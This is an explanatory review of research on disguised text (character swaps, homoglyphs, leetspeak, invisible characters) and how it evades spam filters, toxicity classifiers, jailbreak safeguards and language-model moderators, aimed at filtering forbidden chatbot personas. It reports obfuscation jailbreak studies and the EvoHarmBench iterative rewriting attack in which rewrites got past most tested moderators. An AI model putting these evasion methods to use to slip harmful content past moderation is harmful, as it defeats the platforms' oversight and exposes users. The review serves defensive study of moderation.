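In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) measured how damaged text changes tokens in five families of tokenizers. At a damage rate of 10%, each changed character altered between 2.7 and 3.7 tokens, depending on the tokenizer, while deleting a whole word altered 1.0 to 1.7.

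They also tested nine sentence-embedding models, which many similarity scores rely on. These models turn each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. A filter can use the lists to measure how similar a new persona is to known forbidden ones. When the team removed 10% of the words from its test sentences, the models kept 87–89% of their usual agreement with human ratings of similarity. When it replaced 10% of the characters at random, they kept only 51–63%.

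At an error rate of 10%, nearly half of all six-letter words contain at least one wrong character. Someone disguising a persona would change far fewer words, but would choose the ones the filter relies on most. Training on noisy text raised one model's figure only from 52% to 59%, while a model that processes single characters, and so has no whole-word tokens to lose, kept 70%.

Classifiers can fail in the same way. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) describes a test of a detector of AI-written text built on RoBERTa, a small language model. Swapping about 15 characters per text for look-alike characters let 13% of the texts escape detection. About 60 swaps let 41% escape, and further swaps made no difference. A safety classifier built on the same model would probably have similar trouble, though this is an inference. Disguising a word might also raise the classifier's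 score if its training examples included disguised advertisements, because it might have learned to treat broken-up words as a warning sign.

Good results on clean text don't guarantee good results on misspelled text. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared 41 language models at sorting users' requests by purpose. The model that was most accurate on clean text lost almost nine times as much accuracy from typing errors as its successor did.

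### How a large model recovers the word

Large language models use tokenizers too, so they receive the same kind of fragments. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models multiple-choice questions broken into single letters. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer the researchers checked whether the model's internal state matched the tokens that the letters would normally form. At the best layer, the models had rebuilt between 51% and 97% of those tokens.

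When the team erased the rebuilt words from the early layers onward, the models answered far fewer questions correctly. Erasing them only from later layers did little harm, presumably because the models had already used them.

The largest of the three, with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), lost between 4 and 8 percentage points of accuracy when its input was split into single letters. A 7-billion-parameter model lost 2 to 9 points, and a 3-billion-parameter model lost more than 30. Size may not be the only reason, since the three come from different companies. Training also matters. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that models could write sensible replies to text split this way only after developers had trained them to follow instructions.

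The surrounding words help a model make sense of "cas1no" despite the wrong character. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, traced this process in five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the early layers, the damaged words had the most influence on whether the model recovered, but in later layers the influence shifted to the undamaged words around them. Scrambling the letters inside words did less harm than deleting or replacing whole words, although accuracy fell steadily as the damage increased.

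A chatbot can't always work out an altered word from context. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added typing errors to arithmetic problems that models had previously solved. The answer became wrong 77% of the time when an error hit a number, and 33% of the time otherwise. A number usually appears only once, and nothing else in the problem reveals what it was. By contrast, the description "a retired cas1no dealer who teaches probability with a pack of cards" leaves few possibilities for the altered word. A disguised name in a persona with no description would be harder to recover, for the chatbot as well as for the filter.

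Small classifiers also use context, but less well, because they have fewer parameters and have usually been trained on much less text, including less of the misspelled text that is common on the internet.

### When a disguise works

Let M(x) be what the chatbot takes a text x to mean, and let F(x) be 1 if the filter flags x and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the filter flags the plain version, so F(x) = 1. An altered version x' evades the filter when

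M(x') = M(x) and F(x') = 0.

A creator can disguise text only so far, because the chatbot must still understand it. If the disguise is too heavy, the filter may let the text through, but the chatbot won't play the forbidden persona. Some teachers could benefit from text that chatbots can't understand. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) describes altering course problems with look-alike characters that people can read and chatbots can't. Popular chatbots could still read many of these characters, so the researchers had to search for ones that worked.

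A useful disguise therefore has to be strong enough to fool the filter and weak enough for the chatbot. If the two were equally good at interpreting text, there would be no room between these limits. Suppose the filter based its decision entirely on the meaning that the chatbot finds, so that F(x) = g(M(x)) for some rule g. Whenever M(x') = M(x), it would follow that F(x') = F(x) = 1, and every disguise that worked on the chatbot would fail on the filter. (The filter could still make mistakes about plain text, if its rule was bad.)

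No real filter meets this standard exactly. M(x') = M(x) is also a simplification, because a chatbot can understand only part of a text, or understand it in one conversation and not in the next. A language model used as the filter reads text more like the chatbot does, but not identically. In *SinoGlyphBench* (2026), altered Chinese characters lowered the moderation accuracy of 12 language models by about five percentage points. A later section covers how well trained guard models, large-model judges and activation probes perform.

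There is also a mathematical argument that some gap will always remain. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that, for some language models, no filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model. Their proof hides the harmful instruction in a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic problem that is quick to create but takes a set amount of computing to solve, which the model has time to do but the filter doesn't. The proof assumes that such puzzles exist.

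They conclude that safety cannot come from filters outside the model. This is a good reason to doubt any promise of a filter that catches everything, but it has little bearing on misspellings such as "cas1no". They built their models specifically for the proof and admit that the models behave in contrived ways. Recovering a misspelled word takes very little computing, so a modest filter could learn to do it.

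### Two studies that seem to disagree

In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, Maddula (2026) tested whether chatbots still understand altered text. Maddula had a language model write 300 harmful requests, then used simple rules to convert each into six altered forms, making 2,100 prompts including the originals. Five small models, with roughly 3 to 9 billion parameters, each answered all 2,100. A much larger model then sorted the 10,500 answers into four groups: harmful help, safe handling (mostly refusals), failure to understand, and too unclear to classify.

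| Form of the request | Harmful | Safe | Not understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 22.9% | 76.9% | 0.3% |
| Added emoji | 20.3% | 79.6% | 0.1% |
| Invisible characters | 17.2% | 82.1% | 0.7% |
| Homoglyphs | 16.9% | 76.3% | 6.3% |
| Digits for letters (leetspeak) | 2.4% | 60.4% | 36.5% |
| Leetspeak, homoglyphs and emoji | 2.4% | 62.4% | 34.5% |
| Encoded text | 0.1% | 32.9% | 65.6% |

After the lighter changes, the models still understood the requests and still gave most of the harmful answers. Leetspeak and encoding nearly eliminated harmful answers, mainly because the models could no longer understand the requests. Of the 343 plain requests that had produced harmful help, 242 became incomprehensible to the models in leetspeak and only 67 led to a safe answer. One model wrote that it had decoded a request, then gave a recipe for tomato sauce. A test that measured only harmful help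 would have recorded these misunderstandings as an improvement in safety.

Mistral 7B alone produced 85% of the harmful answers. It complied with 91% of the plain requests and misunderstood 84% of the leetspeak requests. Gemma 2 9B misunderstood only 3% of the leetspeak requests, yet its harmful answers still fell from 12% to about 2%, so failure to understand can't explain that drop. The odd spelling may have made the model more cautious.

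Maddula's figures for how often the models misunderstood requests are probably somewhat high. A person checked 29 answers that the judge had labeled as misunderstandings, all from the three most heavily altered forms, and agreed with 19 of the labels. The models also ran in a compressed form that may have made them worse at interpreting damaged text. And the rules changed every matching letter in a request, whereas someone writing a persona can disguise one word and leave the rest as context.

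Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They tried five ways of getting harmful answers from seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 50 prompts of each kind. Obfuscation had the highest success rate, 62.3%, and worked at least sometimes on every model. Hypothetical scenarios succeeded 53.4% of the time and direct requests 7.7%.

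Four models appear in both studies, so the choice of models explains little of the difference. In Maddula's test, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful help on at most 0.3% of the requests in any of the three most heavily altered forms. Niloy and Rahaman's figure for the same model is 60%.

Most of the conflict comes from the scoring. Niloy and Rahaman counted an answer as a success if the judge, a 14-billion-parameter model, rated it harmful or partly harmful. Partly harmful answers included those with heavy caveats or missing details. The judge received only the first 500 characters of each answer and was one of the seven models under test. It rated only 7.1% of the answers to obfuscated prompts as fully harmful. Niloy and Rahaman call their headline result provisional because an early check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm.

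Their second scoring method was worse. It counted any answer of 50 characters or more as a success unless the answer contained a listed refusal phrase, so the tomato sauce recipe would have counted. The list used straight apostrophes, but some models typed curly ones, which look similar. As a result, the method counted at least 80 refusals among its 472 "successes".

The kinds of obfuscation also differed. Besides leetspeak and an encoding, Niloy and Rahaman used ciphers, letters separated by other characters, and foreign languages. A model that can't decode a cipher may still understand a foreign language, and an average over all of them doesn't show such differences.

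Obfuscation still produced fully harmful answers most often, in 25 of 350 cases (7.1%), compared with about 20 of 1,400 for the other four methods combined. The two studies are therefore compatible. Heavy disguises often confuse small models, but some disguises leave enough meaning for a model to act on and also make it less likely to refuse.

Maddula didn't put a filter in front of the models, and Niloy and Rahaman did so only in a small side experiment with 10 obfuscated prompts and 10 role-play prompts. A keyword filter reduced the successes from 10 to 7 on Mistral 7B and from 9 to 5 on Llama 3.1 8B. A filter that checked for unusual characters and encodings made no difference. These results are too weak to support a claim about filters, because the experiment used so few prompts and relied on the faulty second method for scoring.

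### Do stronger chatbots read disguised text better?

The most capable models generally cope better with misspellings than small models do, but the advantage is smaller than one might expect. Zhu and colleagues altered one character in 10% of the words in four sets of reasoning questions. GPT-5.4 lost an average of 9 percentage points of accuracy when the wrong character came from a neighboring key and 5 points when two letters were swapped. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 14 and 17 points, respectively. With extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 lost more, about 15 and 9 points. They suggest that a long chain of reasoning carries an early misreading forward. They tested GPT-5.4 on only 100 questions per set, so small differences may be due to chance.

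Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, found an even narrower gap. They applied several word-level changes, including typing errors and stray spaces, to six multiple-choice tests and recorded the most damaging change for each test. With those changes, Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of about 6.5 points, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost 9.3, and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters lost 9.4. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

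These tests probably understate how well large models would understand a disguised persona. An exam question can depend on one number or small word, but a chatbot needs only the general idea to play a gambler. In Maddula's results, GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model larger than the other five, misunderstood 4% of the leetspeak requests, which fits this view. Maddula reports this model separately because some of its answers came from a run with different settings.

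A platform that replaces a small chatbot with a larger one but keeps the old filter may therefore make disguises more effective. The larger chatbot will understand heavy misspellings that confused the smaller one, and the filter will still miss them. A better model may also refuse more often. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, handled 94% of the leetspeak requests safely. But character platforms that run their own, more permissive models can't rely on that.

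## What did spam filtering learn about disguised words?

Email had this problem long before chatbots did. Advertisers disguised words so that people could read them but filters would miss them, and engineers have tried one defense after another since the 1990s. Most of the published measurements date from before 2025, so they are more useful for understanding why a defense worked or failed than for judging today's mail filters.

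### Keyword rules

Early filters used hand-written rules. Brian Hayes's *American Scientist* column *How Many Ways Can You Spell V1@gra?* (2007) gives the example of a rule against the phrase "Free softwares!!", which fails when the next advertisement offers cheap softwares. Simple rules could still catch most spam in some cases. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) reports that checking for the word "click" alone caught 79.7% of one collection of spam and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the legitimate mail. Catching the last few percent of spam was much harder, and stricter rules flagged more legitimate messages.

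In 2004 Rob Cockerham, who ran a humorous website, counted the ways to write "Viagra", a drug spammers constantly advertised. He listed possible substitutes for each letter, including 12 characters for the "i", and got 62,424 spellings. Allowing any of 192 characters before, between and after the letters raised the total to 600,426,974,379,824,381,952.

Hayes points out that nobody could read most of these spellings, but a conservative count still gives at least a million readable ones. Hayes also checked which spellings spammers used, and found 113 in about 10,000 spam messages. In a larger collection of 88,324 messages, received over three years, the ordinary spelling was by far the most common. Spammers also reused their disguises, and one version with a single digit appeared more than 400 times. The messages came from only one person's mail, but they suggest that a filter can do well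 by learning the disguises in circulation, without anticipating every possible one.

### Filters that learn

A naive Bayes filter learns from messages people have already sorted into spam and legitimate mail. Sahami, Dumais and colleagues tested one in 1998 in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, and Graham's essay popularized the idea four years later.

Graham's version gives each word a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that a message containing it is spam. A word that appears often in spam and rarely in other mail scores close to 1. The filter then combines the scores. For three words with scores a, b and c, the probability that the message is spam is

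P = abc / (abc + (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)).

The method is "naive" because it treats each word as independent evidence, even though a message that mentions a casino is more likely to mention a bonus.

Graham's filter used the 15 words with the most extreme scores, gave a score of 0.4 to any word it had never seen, and treated a message as spam if P was above 0.9. Suppose a short message contains "casino", "bonus" (0.80) and "dinner" (0.10), and no other word affects P. The table shows what happens when the sender changes "casino".

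| First word | Its score | P | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| casino | 0.98 | 0.96 | Blocked |
| cas1no, never seen before | 0.40 | 0.23 | Delivered |
| cas1no, after the filter has learned it | 0.99 | 0.98 | Blocked |

At first, a new spelling such as "cas1no" replaces the strongest evidence that a message is spam with weak evidence that it is legitimate. But few honest people write "cas1no", so once the filter has processed enough spam containing it, the spelling becomes stronger evidence of spam than the ordinary word. For this reason, Graham expected learning filters to keep up with spammers.

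But Graham's filter ignored words that had appeared fewer than about five times. A new spelling sent in a million advertisements will soon reach that count, but one saved in a single persona may not. A learning filter should therefore work better against disguises that many creators share, such as those spread through forums, than against one that a creator has just invented.

Spammers could also confuse these filters by putting spaces between the letters of a word, so that the software might treat each letter as a separate word, or by adding a long passage of innocent text to dilute the evidence. American Scientist cites experiments suggesting that such padding works mainly when spammers can find out which messages get through. Creators can find this out when a persona form rejects entries immediately.

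### Recovering the intended word

Another approach is to work out what the writer meant and give the corrected text to the filter. Lee and Ng did this in *Spam Deobfuscation using a Hidden Markov Model* (2005), with a statistical method already common in speech recognition.

A hidden Markov model treats what we can see as the result of a process that we can't. Here we see the disguised text, and the hidden process is the spammer spelling out ordinary words. For each letter, the spammer might type it, replace it with a character that looks or sounds like it, skip it, or add a meaningless character after it. The model assigns probabilities to these choices and to the words in its dictionary, and an algorithm searches for the most probable sequence of words.

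Given "cas1no", for example, the model would test "casino", which requires one common substitution. It might also test "cast no", but that requires a less common substitution and a missing space. The model would therefore choose "casino", without anyone having to list "cas1no" in advance.

Lee and Ng trained the model on 160 lines of spam that they had corrected by hand, and gave it a dictionary of 45,475 words. In 606 new lines, it recovered 796 of 849 disguised words, or 93.8%. It processed only 240 characters per second, so a full 32,000-character persona definition would have taken more than two minutes on the computers of the time. In *Dynamically Weighted Hidden Markov Model for Spam Deobfuscation*, Lee, Jeong and Choi later reduced the model's size by grouping similar states.

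The model also made mistakes on words missing from its dictionary, changing "corvette" to "corbett" and "dieting" to "editing". When Lee and Ng added a component for unknown words, the model got only 80 of 162 such words right, and its recovery of disguised words fell to 92.0%. They considered this a minor issue for spam because a filter's dictionary can easily include the words spammers use. It would matter more for personas because they have invented names.

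Spam researchers also tried to detect disguise without decoding it, using clues such as punctuation inside words and the number of words missing from the dictionary. This classifier was right only 70% of the time on a test set in which half the lines were disguised, so guessing would have scored 50%. A version based on hidden Markov models reached 84%. Ordinary email also contains typing errors, emoticons and odd web addresses, which such a classifier can misclassify as disguise.

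Lee and Ng's model handled only 70 characters, all from a standard English keyboard, but spammers could also use Unicode's many look-alike letters. Liu and Stamm (2007) built a tool that replaced look-alikes with a common form before SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, checked the message. Sørensen and Larsen (2008), in *WordAdjust*, built another tool for SpamAssassin that also dealt with scrambled and misspelled words. Sokolov, Olufowobi and Herndon (2020), in *Visual Spoofing in content based spam detection*, found that messages with letters from another alphabet could still bypass existing filters.

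### RETVec and Gmail

Google's RETVec instead makes the classifier less sensitive to spelling. Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe it in *RETVec* as a text vectorizer, software that turns words into lists of numbers for a classifier to use. It replaces the tokenizer, which can break a misspelled word into unrelated fragments.

RETVec writes each character's Unicode number in binary, for up to 16 characters per word. A small neural network with about 230,000 parameters then converts the result into a list of 256 numbers. The researchers trained the network on words from 157 languages, with 20 copies of each word, 16 of them altered by random deletions, insertions, substitutions or swaps. They trained it to give copies of the same word similar lists and different words dissimilar ones. "Cas1no" should therefore get a list similar to that of "casino", even if that exact misspelling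 never appeared in training.

According to Google (2023), switching the Gmail spam classifier to RETVec improved the spam detection rate by 38%, reduced the false positive rate by 19.4%, and cut the model's use of TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips, by 83%. Google does not define the 38%. If it means that Gmail caught 38% more spam, the old classifier must have been missing more than a quarter of it.

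The paper by Bursztein and colleagues provides a likely explanation. In a test on Google's internal data, RETVec raised recall by about 0.51 percentage points at a false positive rate of 0.80%, catching 38% of the spam that the old model missed. This implies that recall rose from about 98.7% to 99.2%, which is a real improvement for a service as large as Gmail but much smaller than "38%" suggests. The lower false positive rate must come from a separate measurement, because the paper's test held that rate constant. The paper also measures speed differently, reporting that the model takes 30% less time to respond.

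RETVec did less well against software that searches for changes that fool a particular classifier. The researchers ran three such attacks on small models that sort news stories by topic. The attacks succeeded 44.8% of the time against the model with RETVec and 71.3% of the time against one with SentencePiece, the tokenizer RETVec replaced in the Gmail test. RETVec also processes text word by word, so a word broken by spaces presumably still reaches the classifier in pieces.

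The page for the public code of Google Research's *RETVec* has carried a notice since April 2025 that Google no longer maintains the code. Gmail may still use its own version, but a persona platform that adopted the public one would have to maintain it itself.

### Signals outside the text

Mail providers have always been able to use more than a message's wording. In the 1998 test by Sahami and colleagues, a filter that used only words caught 94.3% of junk mail and wrongly flagged 6.6% of legitimate mail. Adding about 35 suspicious phrases didn't change the share of junk mail caught. Then adding about 20 other features, such as the sender's type of internet domain and the time of day, raised that share to 98.3% and eliminated the false positives. The extra features clearly helped, although the exact figures are imprecise because the test set had only 251 messages.

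Google later built a system around the sender's reputation. *The War Against Spam* (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen) explains that Gmail counted how much spam and legitimate mail came from each source, such as a domain or an IP address (the number that identifies a computer on the internet). It based these counts on automatic filters and on users who clicked "Report Spam" or "Not Spam". Gmail immediately labeled mail from sources with very low reputations as spam, so better spelling or disguises would not have helped those senders.

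*Detecting Spammers with SNARE* (Hao, Syed and colleagues, 2009) tested how well a filter could detect spammers without reading their messages. The filter used clues such as the distance between sender and recipient and the number of other mail senders with nearby IP addresses. It detected about 70% of spammers, with a false positive rate of 0.2% to 0.3%. The labels for who was a spammer came from the security company McAfee's existing reputation scores, so the test partly measured agreement with another filter.

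Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* says Gmail now blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. This figure covers the whole system, including its checks on links, so it doesn't measure how well Gmail would recognize a disguised word in a text with no sender.

### Disguised email in 2025 and 2026

Large providers now also use language models. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*, from December 2024, describes a model trained on phishing, malware and spam that blocked 20% more spam than before and reviewed 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day. Google does not break the improvement down by type of message, so it is unknown how much came from catching disguised words.

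Phishers still use old tricks to disguise words. Microsoft (2026) found a large phishing campaign that split financial words such as "funding" with invisible characters so that email filters would not recognize them. Detections rose sharply on February 9, 2026, and stayed high on weekdays for about three months. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'invisible' Unicode characters to sneak phishing lures into emails* reports a peak of more than 2.3 million messages a day. Almost 150 sender domains, all with financial themes, accounted for 96% of the messages Microsoft flagged for this technique.

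Because of that concentration, a mail provider can block or distrust the domains as well as filtering the text. The security company Hexnode reports that, according to Microsoft, layered protections caught most of the messages without depending on any single check for unusual characters. Microsoft (2025) gives a similar explanation of how it stopped an earlier campaign that attackers had disguised with AI. Its systems used infrastructure, behavior and message context, which the disguise left largely unchanged.

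The display name in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program, is a closer parallel to a persona field because it is a short stored text, like a character's name or tagline. Microsoft reports that attackers first called themselves "Help Desk", then switched to other words and added symbols or invisible characters to avoid detection. Microsoft responded by connecting evidence from Teams with evidence from email and other services, which a company that runs only a chatbot site can't do.

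### Which of these signals exist for a persona?

| Signal | Email | Public character | Private character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's record | Domain, IP address and past mail | Creator's account and other characters | Creator's account and other characters |
| Volume | Often thousands of similar messages | Number of copies and visitors | Usually one copy and one user |
| Links | Common in scams | Sometimes present | Rarely needed |
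| User reports | From recipients | From visitors | Unlikely |

When an account submits a public persona, the platform can consider the account's history as well as the text. An account that has already published five forbidden personas deserves a closer check when it submits a sixth. New accounts have no history, however, and they can be cheap. Taylor and colleagues found that spammers opened thousands of free email accounts and got other people to solve the puzzles meant to keep software out.

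User reports are also likely to be less useful for chatbot characters than for email, because visitors usually choose a character, whereas spam arrives unrequested. Someone who went looking for a forbidden character has little reason to report it. Even many email users rarely or never report spam.

Google says a Gmail model delays fewer than 0.05% of messages, on average, to check them more thoroughly for phishing. A character site could likewise hold back a few suspicious entries while a large-model judge or a person examines them. Most creators would probably mind a short delay less than a wrongful block.

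A platform has little evidence about a private character beyond the account's record and the character's text, unless it also checks the conversations. The creator is usually the only user and won't report the character. The creator can also disguise the text more heavily than a spammer could, because only the chatbot has to understand it, not a stranger.

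## What did toxicity moderation learn about disguised words?

Many websites that publish comments check them for insults, threats and hate speech with a toxicity classifier, which scores how abusive each comment is. The best known is Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. The New York Times and other publishers adopted it, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day.

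Persona text resembles abusive comments more than it resembles mass-mailed spam. One person typically writes an abusive comment for one occasion, and its meaning can depend on who is talking to whom. Most personas are also short texts by individuals, and an odd word in a tagline may make sense only to fans of a particular series.

### What a toxicity score means

Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. To train the first model, panels of ten people rated comments on a scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy". The model's score, between 0 and 1, is its confidence that a comment is toxic, not a measure of severity, so a comment that scores 0.9 isn't necessarily worse than one that scores 0.6.

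*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. It notes that Jigsaw normalized the scores on a collection in which half the comments were toxic, unlike any real website. If a score of 0.9 meant nine-to-one odds that a comment in that collection was toxic, the same score on a site where one comment in 100 is toxic would mean odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%. Forbidden personas are probably rare too, so a platform has to set its threshold using its own data.

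Perspective also scored each text without its context, and it processed only the first 501 characters, a limit missing from its public documentation. A platform that sent a full 32,000-character definition to Perspective in one piece would have left more than 98% of it unchecked.

### Small changes to nine phrases

In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) took nine insulting phrases from Perspective's demonstration page, with toxicity scores between 79% and 91%. They changed the abusive words slightly, by repeating or swapping letters or by inserting dots or spaces, and the scores fell to between 2% and 20%. A change that worked in one phrase was likely to work in others.

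Nine hand-picked phrases can't establish how often such changes succeed, but a second test on them helps explain the result. When the researchers added "not", so that the text said someone was *not* an idiot, the scores stayed between 65% and 84%. The model was apparently reacting to certain words, much as a word-list filter does.

Jigsaw soon improved the Perspective model. Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) retested the altered phrases in *All You Need is "Love"*, and the scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.94. They then changed the spacing and added one friendly word, and every phrase scored 0.37 or less. Perspective labeled anything below 0.40 as unlikely to be toxic.

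### Whole words or single characters?

In their main experiment, Gröndahl and colleagues compared seven hate-speech classifiers. Five used whole words and replaced any word missing from their vocabulary with a generic "unknown" marker, so they couldn't distinguish "cas1no" from any other unknown word. The other two used sequences of one to five characters, and "cas1no" still shares "cas" and "no" with "casino".

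The researchers altered the hateful texts in several ways and measured F1, which combines recall R with precision P, the share of flagged texts that really are hateful:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A perfect classifier scores 1. The table gives the range of scores across the models of each type, before and after the researchers retrained them with altered examples.

| Change to the text | Character models | Retrained | Word models | Retrained |
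|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | – | 0.43–0.76 | – |
| Two letters swapped | 0.55–0.60 | 0.71 | 0.23–0.40 | 0.35–0.67 |
| Digits for letters | 0.59–0.61 | 0.73–0.74 | 0.00–0.19 | 0.33–0.77 |
| Spaces inserted | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.04–0.43 | 0.34–0.66 |
| Spaces removed | 0.54–0.56 | 0.75–0.76 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00–0.02 |
| Harmless words added | 0.47–0.50 | 0.67–0.72 | 0.01–0.64 | 0.27–0.75 |

Character models were much more robust than word models to changes in spelling and spacing. Retraining helped most where the alteration followed a fixed rule, as with digits. It could not help word models with missing spaces, because an entire comment then becomes one unknown word. For character models, the remedy was to delete all spaces during both training and use, which lowered F1 by at most 0.03.

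Some of the gap between the character and word models may come from their training data, since both character models were trained on Wikipedia comments and all five word models on tweets. But the mechanism is easy to understand, and Google's later work on Perspective and Gmail also moved away from fixed vocabularies.

Adding harmless words, as spammers had done years earlier, hurt both types. It doesn't affect a word list, since one listed word is enough to trigger a block.

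### Spellings that people really use

Researchers usually test classifiers with errors generated by software, which can produce thousands in seconds. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) instead collected spellings that people had used. They extracted over 600,000 from more than 18 million sentences, many of them abusive, by grouping words that sound alike and are only a few edits apart.

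Machine-made spellings appeared in real comments less often than human ones. TextBugger, a program that imitates typing errors, generated variants of more than 3,000 offensive words, and only 7.1% of those variants appeared in 34 million news comments. The figure was below 0.3% for two programs that use accents and look-alike characters, and 55.7% for the human spellings. On Reddit, where the team tested only five very common swear words, 51.6% of TextBugger's variants appeared, compared with 82.4% of the human spellings.

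People stretch words ("casiiiino"), hyphenate them ("ca-si-no"), spell them by sound ("kaseeno") or use capitals to bring out a second meaning ("caSINo"). Software that swaps neighboring letters or replaces a letter with one from an adjacent key produces none of these. A model trained on that software's output learns to undo those errors, but its training data may include nothing like a word with six extra letters. Spelling correctors that look only for small edits have the same weakness.

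Le and colleagues tested this with NeuSpell, a spelling corrector built on common misspellings and random letter changes. They attacked two classifiers with software that tried one spelling after another until the verdict changed. When accents and look-alike characters had already been cleaned up, TextBugger's spellings and the human ones each succeeded about 81% of the time. Adding NeuSpell cut the success rate to 66% for TextBugger's spellings, but only to 74% for the human ones. This is indirect evidence about classifiers, because the corrector was the component trained on artificial errors.

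Training a classifier on disguised spellings written by people gave it partial protection. In a test on cyberbullying comments, the training lowered the success rate of those spellings from 71% to 35%. When the attacking software could also use TextBugger's spellings, the training lowered its success rate from 88% to 67%. Human spellings fooled a different classifier, which converted each word to a code for its sound, only 15% of the time, but human and TextBugger spellings together still fooled it 92% of the time. A defender therefore needs examples of both kinds of spelling.

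The team also randomly replaced words in 200 toxic comments with human spellings. What they call Perspective's precision fell from 0.95 to 0.90 when they changed a quarter of each comment and to 0.82 when they changed half. Because all 200 comments were toxic, this figure is presumably the share that Perspective caught. It was much lower, at 0.12, when software searched for the most damaging spellings, both human and machine-made.

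### The end of Perspective

Jigsaw's next model had no fixed vocabulary. In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) describe a system that processes text byte by byte (a byte is the unit of storage that holds one basic letter) and learns which bytes to group together. They chose this design partly to cope with misspellings, emoji and other disguises. It did better than their token-based comparison model in many languages, but not in English, and they described resistance to deliberate alterations as ongoing work. A year later, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, still found "troubling shortcomings" in several categories of toxic language.

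Perspective will run until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and Jigsaw will not help customers move to a replacement. Jigsaw says that AI has advanced and that demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen.

Jigsaw also caused problems for customers while the service was running by retraining the model without version numbers or a log of changes. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that rescored a widely used set of prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. The recall of a persona filter bought from another company could change in the same way, even if the buyer changes no settings. The buyer can detect this by regularly rerunning a fixed set of test entries, some of them disguised.

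### What happens when the writer keeps trying?

Moderation systems increasingly use large language models, which recognize misspelled words far better than the classifiers of 2018 did. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026), an August 2026 benchmark from a team at Alibaba, tests whether these systems still work when a writer revises a text after each rejection. It starts with 5,002 real posts from Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms, each of which escaped moderation until a user reported it. The posts cover gambling and fraud, pornography, abuse, spam, and advertising that draws customers to other sites. The researchers sorted them into 229 groups of posts with similar meanings and disguises.

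For each group, a language model rewrites the posts according to a shared strategy. The moderator under test blocks or passes each version and gives a reason. A second model judges whether the harmful meaning is still recognizable, and a third uses the moderator's reasons and the second model's comments to propose a better strategy. The system keeps the new strategy only if it improves the group's score. This process runs for 12 rounds. A rewrite counts as a success if it passes the moderator and keeps enough of the original post's meaning.

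Seven of the 13 moderators were leading general-purpose models. The first column of results gives the share of original posts the moderators missed, and the other columns give the share of rewrites that succeeded.

| Moderator | Original posts | After 12 rounds | Gambling and fraud, after 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% | 97.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% | 84.5% |
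| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% | 71.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% | 92.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% | 97.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% | 95.1% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% | 90.5% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% | 89.8% |

In one group of posts promoting gambling platforms, the moderators caught every original, but on average 86% of the rewrites got past them. Abuse was the hardest category to disguise, with a success rate of 62.5%. Most of the gains came in the early rounds, so a writer may need only a few.

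These rates were measured under conditions that were difficult for the moderators. All the original posts had already got past some platform's filter, and the rewriting system received the moderator's reasons in more detail than few websites would give a user. The moderators were also told to avoid excessive blocking. In the advertising category, for example, they were to allow vague invitations without identifiable contact details. Some misses may therefore be due more to this policy than to a failure to understand the text. Jian and colleagues reply that the instructions were the same before and after rewriting, so leniency alone can't explain the increase.

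The attack's strength also depended on which model did the rewriting. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the attack reached 73% with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the standard rewriter, 40% with a smaller Qwen model, and only 12% with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's result was low mainly because it usually refused, produced a harmless version or added a warning.

The automatic judge of meaning seems to have been strict. People reviewed 438 rewrites that had passed moderation. They recognized harm in 84% of those the benchmark counted as successes and in 77% of those it had rejected as too garbled.

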